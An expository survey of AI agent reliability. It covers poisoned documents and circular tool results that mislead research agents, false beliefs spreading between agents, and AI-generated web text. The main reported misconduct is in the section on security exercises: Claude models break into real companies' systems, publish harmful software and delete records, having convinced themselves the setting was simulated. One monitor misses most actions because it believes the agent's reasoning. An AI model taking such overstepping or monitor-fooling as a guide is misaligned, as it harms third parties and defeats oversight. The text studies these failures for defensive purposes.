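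Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives an example of an error that is easy to build on because nothing appears to have gone wrong. Someone asks how many accounts were reachable from a certain account in March. The database finds 343 but returns only the first 100 rows. An agent that counts the rows will report 100, and that number may later appear in a fraud report.

Checks during a task can keep errors from carrying through to the end. Suppose a check after every block of ten independent steps catches 90% of the faulty blocks, never rejects a good one, and makes the agent redo whatever it rejects. The chance that all hundred steps are correct at the end rises from 37% to 90%, with about nine repeated steps and eleven checks. If the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the agent and catches only 10% of the faulty blocks, the chance is 40%. Zhang therefore recommends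 using ordinary programs to check whatever they can verify, such as whether a count matches the total that the database returned.

### False documents in an agent's notes

A deep research agent searches over many steps, keeps notes and then writes a long report, so a false document has several chances to influence the result. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks, running each agent on three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 397B and Intern-S1-Pro). For every task, the researchers wrote documents that supported one false conclusion and added them to the material the agents could find. Without these documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% of reports endorsed it, and with five, 58.3% did.

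The timing of the false documents mattered more than their number. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they received them partway through, and 85.5% when they received them just before writing. Agents that receive a false document early can still find something in later searches that contradicts or displaces it, while those that receive it just before writing have no searches left.

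An agent's notes can filter out false material or preserve it. WebThinker condenses what it reads into notes and drafts its report section by section, while DeerFlow passes documents along more directly. When the false documents came first, WebThinker endorsed their conclusion in 27.7% of reports and DeerFlow in 53.3%. But in the WebThinker runs with DeepSeek-V4 Pro that the researchers inspected, misleading evidence from early searches reappeared when the agent wrote the report. A short note may also omit details that would have made a reader doubt the original.

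Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check DeerFlow's finished report claim by claim. This lowered the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Adding an instruction to verify evidence from the start lowered it to 15% with one model, but with Intern-S1-Pro the combination did worse than either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

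All three models had separately judged every one of these documents false when asked only to check them. The researchers had revised or dropped any document that one of the checking models accepted, so these unanimous verdicts are weak evidence that the models are good at spotting false documents. The results do show that a model can recognize a document as false when asked only to check it, and still endorse its conclusion in the middle of a long task.

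### Tools that lead an agent in circles

False tool results can also waste an agent's actions without changing its beliefs. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added invented papers, whose references led in a circle, to a database of real ones. The agents had ten tool calls per task. GPT-4o entered the circle in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. The agents used between 44% and 73% of their steps on the invented papers, depending on the agent.

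The researchers also planted false passages among the search results that agents used to judge whether claims were true. One false passage in ten raised the average share of wrong verdicts from 7.9% to 40.2%, and five in ten raised it to 57.9%.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to false claims barely predicts its resistance to circular references. Their figures support this only weakly. Of the four models that used the tools enough for a fair test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both problems and Qwen2.5 72B did worst on both. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

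### Beliefs that outlast their source

When agents publish what they believe, other agents can find it and treat it as evidence. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), using 540 invented claims about things that do not exist. Each network had six agents, including a fabricator instructed to promote the claim. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a small simulated web, read messages from their neighbors, stated whether they accepted the claim and updated their private notes. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it.

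The ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked about them with no other information. After ten rounds in the network, the honest agents' average acceptance rate was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3 32B.

In another test with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers removed the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points.

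This persistence comes partly from the study's design. The honest background pages never mentioned the invented things, so every claim fell into a data void. After the fabricator left, the agents received no new information that should have changed their minds. Their mistake was accepting the claims in the first place on the word of one source and those who had believed it.

Corrections did help. The table shows the acceptance rate for Qwen3 8B at the end of the ten rounds.

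| Measure | Honest agents that accept the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Official labels on the honest background pages | 83.4% |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent, from round 6 | 27.8% |

The labels had little effect, probably because the labeled pages did not address the claim. Sending the correction directly to every agent worked best, but someone has to know that the claim is false and which agents to contact. The researchers did not test whether a false correction would have been just as persuasive.

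### Exercises that reached real companies

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems, partly because they had false information about their own situation. Anthropic analyzed four of these incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during security exercises, built by an outside company, in which a model had to obtain hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic also did not tell them which systems they were allowed to enter. There were seven runs in all, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

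| Model | What it wrongly concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It had reached a complete replica of the internet | Broke into a real company's system, then recognized the company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with almost the same name as the target was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
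| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other people's machines belonged to the exercise | Entered one and read a person's private information |

Mythos 5 saw many signs that its surroundings were real. When it met a website's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a first account from July, gives two of the model's reasons. Mythos 5 did not recognize the genuine organizations that vouched for the websites' identity, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. Gemini 3 had made a similar mistake when it refused to believe that the year was 2025. When security companies' scanners installed the harmful software, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors.

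To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed each tool return from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the returns to be evidence of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as such evidence. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

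The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias. The original model had been told that everything was simulated, which gave it a legitimate reason to interpret the same evidence differently. The copies had not read that statement or the rest of the run. They also answered a direct question, whereas the original model raised the subject only when it chose to. The change in the model's answers during the run is a better sign of bias. Anthropic replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to publish the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, although the model had seen many more real websites.

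### What each error would have cost

Bayes' rule shows how much the models could reasonably rely on what Anthropic had told them. Suppose the prompt justified 99% confidence that the surroundings were simulated. An observation that is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation halves the odds of a simulation, so seven such independent observations would lower the confidence to 44%. A good simulation is supposed to look real, so many observations deserve less weight than that. But if a model treats every realistic detail as a sign of an elaborate simulation, it gives these observations no weight, and no amount of evidence can lower its confidence.

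One of the two possible errors was also much worse than the other. Stopping in a simulation would have spoiled one exercise, while continuing on the real internet harmed strangers. If the second error is a thousand times as bad as the first, the model should continue only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the systems are simulated. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, which could still have been many times too high to justify going on.

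A false belief does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic edited the record of the run to make the surroundings look more clearly real, then replayed it. At one point in the run, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the surroundings might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the next step toward publishing the software about as often as before. When it was told explicitly that it had reached the public internet, it no longer published by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish.

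Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was allowed to enter the company's systems. When asked during replays, it said in 75% of its answers that it had permission, and in 89% that the company was real. Adding a record that showed a business several years old therefore made little difference. It interacted with the company's systems in 67% of replays with the record, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden lowered this to 23%, and a note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. An agent can thus be right that a company is real and still act wrongly because it is mistaken about what it is allowed to do.

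Anthropic's view of the incidents changed between its two reports. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told the models something false and they had arguably been reasonable to believe it. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and been reckless, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. Both explanations are partly right. The exercises would have done no harm if the prompt had been true, but the models also had enough contrary evidence to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, so this kind of behavior does not require an accidental connection.

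The models' training may have contributed, because many of the tasks took place in simulations, where "this isn't real" was the correct conclusion. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly concluded that the setting was fake, so the test cannot show how they would behave if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

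### What developers' written rules require

AI companies' published rules deal more with whose instructions a model should follow than with which facts it should believe. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic published in January 2026, names three kinds of "principals" whose instructions carry weight: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Documents, search results, tool returns and other AI agents are not principals. OpenAI made a similar distinction in the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, quotes a rule that models should assume tool outputs and attached files contain untrusted data and treat any instructions in them as information.

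These rules help against hidden commands but not false statements. They would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, because the false statement came from Anthropic, the models' most trusted principal.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says models can reduce the impact of mistakes in general by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to put human oversight above its own ethical judgment for now, partly because mistaken beliefs or a limited understanding of its situation may lead a model to do harm. They usually prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but think rules make more sense when errors would have very serious consequences or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Both conditions often apply to irreversible actions, such as large payments.

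### Safeguards and their costs

An agent can try out changes on a copy of the data, where mistakes do no harm. Zhang suggests letting agents explore freely this way and applying strict checks only when they release a claim, do something irreversible or store a result for later use. Real changes are harder to undo. Restoring a database does not restore the files that the agent also changed, and it may be unclear which earlier version was correct. Repeating a failed step can also do damage. If the connection drops after the agent orders a bearing, a second attempt may buy another one, unless both orders carry the same reference number and the supplier ignores duplicates.

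Software can require approval before an irreversible step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a separate classifier judges actions that no rule already allows. After three refusals in a row, the user has to decide. Anthropic estimates that this mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary security exercise. Approvals take time, and someone who gets dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for irreversible steps.

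Reminders work best just before the action. In replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its exercise after its target became unreachable, but a second configuration error made the command fail. It tried seven more times and meanwhile broke into other people's machines. In replays, Anthropic let the research model end an impossible task without penalty, and the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

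The drawback is that an agent may give up or ask for help too readily. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practiced on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version without this training because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the training made models lazy. It now considers that decision a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model averaged 4.1, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

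**Dated and sourced notes.** Zhang recommends recording where each stored fact came from, when it was true and when the agent learned it. If someone corrects the March account data on March 10, the system can then mark the saved answer of 343 as possibly out of date before anyone reuses it. Checking only whether the correction changed one of the rows behind the saved answer would miss a correction that added a missing account. The agent should also be unable to change or delete the records, since attackers can induce agents to delete their own traces. But a complete history takes up storage and can conflict with laws that require companies to erase personal data.

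An honest, cautiously worded note could lead the next agent to discard a true fact if that agent handles uncertainty poorly. Zhan and colleagues varied only how confidently claims were worded. Their agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% of those with confident wording. Cautious wording did not help the agents detect false claims.

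A second system can monitor an agent's actions, but it may adopt the agent's false belief. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When that reasoning was hidden, it flagged about half. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, though. In the research model's run, the monitor detected a problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

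A barrier that does not depend on anyone's interpretation avoids both problems. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. An exercise can run without internet access, but an agent that buys bearings has to reach real suppliers, so it needs narrower barriers, such as a spending limit or a list of approved sellers.

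## How much AI-generated text is in circulation, and what errors it adds

People use the language models behind AI agents to produce articles, reviews and whole websites, and the agents add text of their own. Discussions of this material tend to treat three questions as one: how much text comes from AI, how much of that text is false, and how much of it anyone reads. The answers can differ widely. A website with a thousand generated pages that nobody opens increases the amount of AI text but not the amount people read. One false AI answer at the top of a popular search can mislead a great many people, even though it adds almost nothing to the total amount of text.

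According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything this British fact-checking charity checks. O'Leary, its author, adds that people saw the 112 items in the underlying study tens of millions of times. But the figure of nearly a quarter doesn't measure how often AI-generated content is false. If AI produced a quarter of all content, and that content was false as often as the rest, AI would still produce a quarter of the falsehoods.

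### What a detector's count means

Nobody can ask five million web pages who wrote them, so researchers use detectors, programs that judge from word choice and sentence patterns whether a language model wrote a text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The share of pages it flags mixes correct flags with false alarms:

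flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6% of pages. The true share of pages containing AI text is then (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 pages, about 118 contain AI text, and the detector flags 106 of them. It also flags 494 of the 9,882 human-written pages, so more than four in five flags are wrong.

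Small errors in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity is 0.99, the same raw count of 6% means a true share of 5.6%, and if it is 0.94, there may be no AI text at all. As AI text becomes more common, missed pages eventually outnumber false alarms. For the detector in the example, the raw count is too high when the true share is below one third and too low when it is above.

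Judging whole websites instead of single pages reduces both missed AI text and false alarms. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) combined a detector's scores for 15 pages per site to find sites that consist mostly of AI text. Using 15 pages instead of one reduced the share of such sites it missed from about 15% to about 1.5%, and false alarms from 0.7% to 0.12%. More pages do not help when the detector makes the same mistake on all of them. The method still flagged a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to classify text that language models have memorized as AI-generated.

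By this method, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected between January and July 2026 were mostly AI text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. This is a lower bound, according to He and Govindan, because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models.

### Five million pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of the correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of the archived pages, and counted a page as AI text if a language model had written or edited it. They estimate that about 24% of these pages contained AI text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025,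 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages archived before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. They had set it to flag 1% of human text in standard tests, but it flagged 4.5% of the old pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, apparently because of website templates. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, which suggests that Open Pangram's flags there were mistakes. Without a correction for false alarms, Open Pangram would label roughly 37% of bilingual pages as AI text, compared with the corrected estimate of 20.2%.

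It is harder to measure how many AI-generated pages the detector misses, because this requires texts known to come from AI. In tests on material it had not trained on, Open Pangram caught about 73% of fully generated English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. The 36% figure comes from tests on a few languages and on text from 2023 models, and the researchers treat it as a minimum. If the detector catches twice that share, the estimate for non-English pages would fall by about half, and the overall estimate of 24% would fall by roughly three percentage points. For English pages, the researchers also used a second detector, but it often misses the same AI texts as Open Pangram, so the method probably undercounts AI text on those pages.

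The average also hides large differences between parts of the web.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |

"Central" sites are those with a high PageRank, a score based on links. The most central include those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and the least central include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon. The two least central of the six tiers hold 70.5% of the pages and account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021. Language, page length and type of address explain little of the gap between the tiers. A purchasing agent will find more AI text when it reads about small suppliers than when it reads a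 regulator's rules, but this alone does not show which pages are accurate.

### Why other counts differ

Other counts range from 9% to 50%, largely because they sample different kinds of text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, sampled English-language pages of every age. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, counted only new articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

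| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
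| He and Govindan | Sites that are mostly AI text, first half of 2026 | 21% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the age of the pages counted. Most of the web's older pages predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so counts of new pages find a higher share of AI-generated text. Pew's 35%, however, covers only pages with a publication date, an unusual group that makes up 10% to 15% of all pages.

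Pew Research Center found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues found it on 33% of pages that are only in English, even though both used Open Pangram on the same archive, a month apart. A rough calculation suggests that page selection and detector error could account for most of the difference. Including bilingual pages lowers the 33% to about 28%. If Pew's sample also contained the short pages that Visokay and colleagues left out, and these held no AI text, the share falls to about 16%. Pew did not correct for detector error, and its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If 16% of pages held AI text, a detector that catches 73% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 12% of all pages, close to Pew's 10%.

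Graphite's count also seems to conflict with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues report. AI's share of new articles reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. AI's share of all pages can still grow while its share of new articles stays flat. If 20% of all pages are AI text, and each year new pages, half of them AI text, replace a fifth of the old ones, the share rises to 26% after one year and 31% after two. But this growth slows down, while the measured growth has sped up, so the acceleration must have another cause, such as faster replacement of old pages, or more AI text on shop listings and business pages, which Graphite does not count.

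Graphite's detectors had error rates of about 2% or less, so the correction would hardly change its result. However, Graphite measured how often they missed AI articles using only unedited text from three models. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI. How researchers classify these articles affects every count. Visokay and colleagues count a human-written page that a model has polished as AI text, but He and Govindan designed their method to exclude sites that use AI only to polish human writing.

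The figure for newspapers may be low because of the work of editors. AI text appeared in 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% at smaller ones. Authors disclosed it in only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand.

### How much of it is read

Search engines show less AI text than the web contains. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) cites a separate Graphite study in which AI had generated 14% of the articles that ranked in Google search. He and Govindan entered 10,000 how-to questions into Bing in 2025 and found that 13.6% of the sites in the results were mostly AI text. Their figure for the wider web is 20.9%, but it is from 2026, which explains part of the gap. At least one mostly AI site appeared in the top twenty results for about two-thirds of the questions, so an agent that reads many results will often come across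 one.

Another way to estimate the AI share is to weight sites by PageRank, which can be understood as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. The most central tier in Visokay and colleagues' study holds about 4% of pages but gets 30% of that time. Weighting the tiers this way puts the AI share between 15% and 21%, compared with 24% when every page counts equally. But neither readers nor agents click at random, and an agent with a question that few pages answer will end up on the less central sites, where AI text is most common.

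In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) studied nine million long comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They found little AI text overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. The true share was probably higher, because they flagged only comments that the detector rated as almost certainly AI-generated. The flagged comments received about as many net upvotes as human text, so readers do not necessarily avoid AI text.

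AI answers in search results are short, but people see them first. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an experiment on news search, participants opened or had on screen an average of 1,953 words of AI answers and articles, of which 126 came from the AI answers. Participants without AI answers opened articles totaling 1,710 words, so the answers did not replace articles in this experiment. These figures count the words on the page, and participants may not have read all of them.

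### Is AI text wrong more often than human text?

Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that their detector classified as fully AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be 32% to 51% and 2% to 11%, so chance does not explain the difference. Small papers use more AI and probably have fewer people to check facts, which may explain some of it.

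Although AI-generated articles have a higher error rate, humans wrote more of the faulty articles than AI did because they wrote far more articles overall. In every 10,000 of these newspaper articles, about 524 were fully AI-generated and 9,085 were human-written. At the rates above, about 215 of the AI articles and 454 of the human ones contain an invented claim. Leaving aside articles of mixed authorship, AI would account for most of the faulty articles if it wrote more than about 11% of the total.

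Dolezal and colleagues found no such effect on the web as a whole. They had a model pick up to five factual claims from each page and paid 50 people to look for evidence supporting or refuting each claim. They compared the share of claims the checkers refuted with the amount of AI text, month by month. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.19) and could easily be due to chance. Most of the American adults they surveyed believed AI text was making false information more common.

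This is weak evidence that AI text does no harm to accuracy. Each checker assessed claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or about eight a month. If 5% of claims are false, the checkers would see about two false claims a month, too few to detect a moderate increase. They could also mark a claim as "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. An invented quotation from a local official would probably be marked this way, but in the newspaper study it would count against the article.

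In the same study, however, pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages. An agent should therefore give agreement among several such pages less weight than agreement among human-written ones, even if each page is just as accurate.

### Errors in chatbots' answers

Published error rates for chatbots vary widely, largely because testers count different things as errors. In early 2025, the BBC had chatbot answers about the news assessed on seven criteria, including impartiality and the use of sources. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, 51% of the answers had significant issues. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% contained errors and 13% contained invented or misattributed quotations. The 19% figure is the better measure of how often chatbots misstate facts, and it is still high.

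Changes in how often chatbots refuse to answer can also distort comparisons of their error rates. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits of ten chatbots, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that Google's Gemini also often declined to answer before the British election of July 2024. Since NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* scores every answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. Among the questions that the chatbots answered, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than when refusals are counted.

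Full Fact tested chatbots on claims that were still spreading. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after it. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Another Gemini model called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated.

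The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate, because Full Fact did not give the total number of questions and one item on its list can cover the same mistake by several models. The questions were also harder than ordinary ones, because they were about claims that a fact-checker had found worth investigating, often before any other outlet had refuted them. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and gave the model links to social media posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when Google tried them. These objections limit what the test shows about the consumer apps, but many agents use models through the same developer interfaces.

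### Invented references

A language model that writes a report can also invent the sources it cites. It has learned what references look like, so it can produce a plausible author, title, journal and year for a paper that does not exist. The purchasing agent's made-up certificate number is the same kind of error. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes AI hallucinations in a report on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In the article, GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, warns that invented citations are becoming more common.

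An invented reference does more damage than an unsupported sentence because a reader who sees a footnote may assume that someone has checked the claim. A well-known firm's name makes that assumption more likely. But invented references are among the easier errors to catch. An ordinary program can look up each title in a library catalogue and report those it can't find. The program can't determine whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it, so someone still has to read the paper.

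### AI systems that correct errors

The same systems can also spread corrections. In Full Fact's test, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected themselves on other claims. But two Gemini models went on describing a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. In the successful cases, the models passed on corrections of errors that people had found, so this depends on people continuing to find them.

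Models can also refute well-known falsehoods. International Finance's *AI unfiltered* describes an experiment by *Time* magazine in which five leading models correctly refuted 20 false statements by President Donald Trump. Journalists had probably covered these statements at length, which would make them easier to refute than an hour-old rumor. Because the test included no true statements, it could not detect a model that wrongly rejects them.

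A useful corrector has to leave true claims alone, and as with detectors, its usefulness depends on how many of the claims it checks are false. Suppose an AI system recognizes 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If it checks 1,000 claims in ordinary text, of which 50 are false, it catches 45 of them but also rejects about 48 true ones. Correcting all of these automatically would do about as much harm as good. The system would be more useful for flagging claims for a human editor, who would read 93 claims instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 errors. If it instead checks 1,000 disputed claims, of which half are false, it catches 450 and wrongly rejects only 25.

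## How AI output becomes AI input

AI systems can remove errors from the web by checking claims, or add errors by writing articles. Other AI systems may later read the result, creating a feedback loop in which AI output becomes AI input.

AI output becomes AI input mainly through search and training. Search is faster, because any agent can find an AI-written page once a search engine has indexed it. AI search tools cited one invented concept within a week of its publication. Training usually takes months, because a developer has to collect text, train a new model on it and release it. A wrong load rating in an AI-written buying guide could therefore reach the purchasing agent this week through search and next year through its model's training data.

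When AI output is fed back in as AI input, the information can become less accurate, less varied, or both. For example, ten agents might all recommend the same suitable bearing, with no alternatives, or they might give ten different load ratings for it, all of them wrong.

### Four premises

The argument that feedback loops degrade information rests on four premises:

1. AI text makes up a growing share of the text that AI systems could read.
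2. Search tools and AI systems pick it at least in proportion to that share.
3. It is less accurate or less varied than the text it displaces.
4. Nobody corrects its errors between one round and the next.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the corrections. Suppose 5% of the claims in human text are false. AI text repeats the errors in whatever the AI systems read, except for a share c that someone corrects, and adds 2 percentage points of new ones. If AI text makes up a share s of what AI systems read, the share of false claims in their reading settles at

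false share = (5% × (1 − s) + 2% × s) ÷ (1 − s × (1 − c))

| AI share of what AI systems read | False claims if nobody corrects errors | False claims if someone corrects half of the inherited errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 23% | 4.2% |
| 100% | rises by 2 points every round | 4.0% |

Uncorrected errors build up, but slowly when there is plenty of human text to dilute them. If someone corrects half of the inherited errors, the mix of human and AI text ends up more accurate than human text alone. The numbers are invented, but they show that a high share of AI text does not by itself make information less accurate.

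### What ChatGPT cites

The first premise is well supported for the web as a whole, where about 24% of archived pages with enough text contained AI text in August 2026. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) examined the pages that ChatGPT cited in answers to about a thousand questions. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. The detector GPTZero classed 38.9% of the cited pages as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, including pages of mixed human and AI authorship.

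These figures do not show that ChatGPT prefers AI text. Most of the questions asked for comparisons of things like products, brands or restaurants, and marketers publish a lot on such subjects. The share was 45.8% in June for these questions and 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve a personal brand.

Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing firm that also counted AI-written articles. Graphite advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out. It therefore benefits when companies believe that published articles can change AI answers.

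### Answers that converge

The main part of Druck and Smith's study simulates a model that keeps finding its own answers on the web. They chose questions without a single right answer, such as which streamers on the video site Twitch are best. Each simulation started with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited. The model read them and answered the question ten times, then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles. In the next round it answered the question again with these articles among its sources.

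In one version, the articles replaced all the pages at once, and in another, a single article replaced one page per round. In the third and most realistic version, the articles joined the real pages in a pool, from which a search tool picked the passages the model would read.

The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. They counted a general question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged that the answers in every pair it checked were paraphrases of each other. Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had met the definition at the start, before the model had read any of its own articles. The table gives some of the results for comparison questions.

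| Model | How its articles entered | Questions | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | replaced all pages at once | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | replaced one page per round | 101 | 3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | joined a searchable pool | 742 | 7% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | replaced one page per round | 60 | 3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | replaced one page per round | 60 | 2% | 92% |

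A single article had a large effect. When it made up only 10% to 20% of the pages, 23% of the comparison questions for GPT-5.2 Chat collapsed, compared with 29% when the model's articles replaced every page.

Which answers persisted depended partly on chance. By the fifth round of one simulation, every Twitch streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One streamer who had been in half of the first answers was now in all ten, while another who had often appeared was in none. When the researchers ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time.

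The study found a loss of variety. It could not detect a loss of truth, because the researchers left out factual questions, to which users usually want identical answers. A model that rated the pages gave the AI system's own articles and the original pages equal scores for accuracy.

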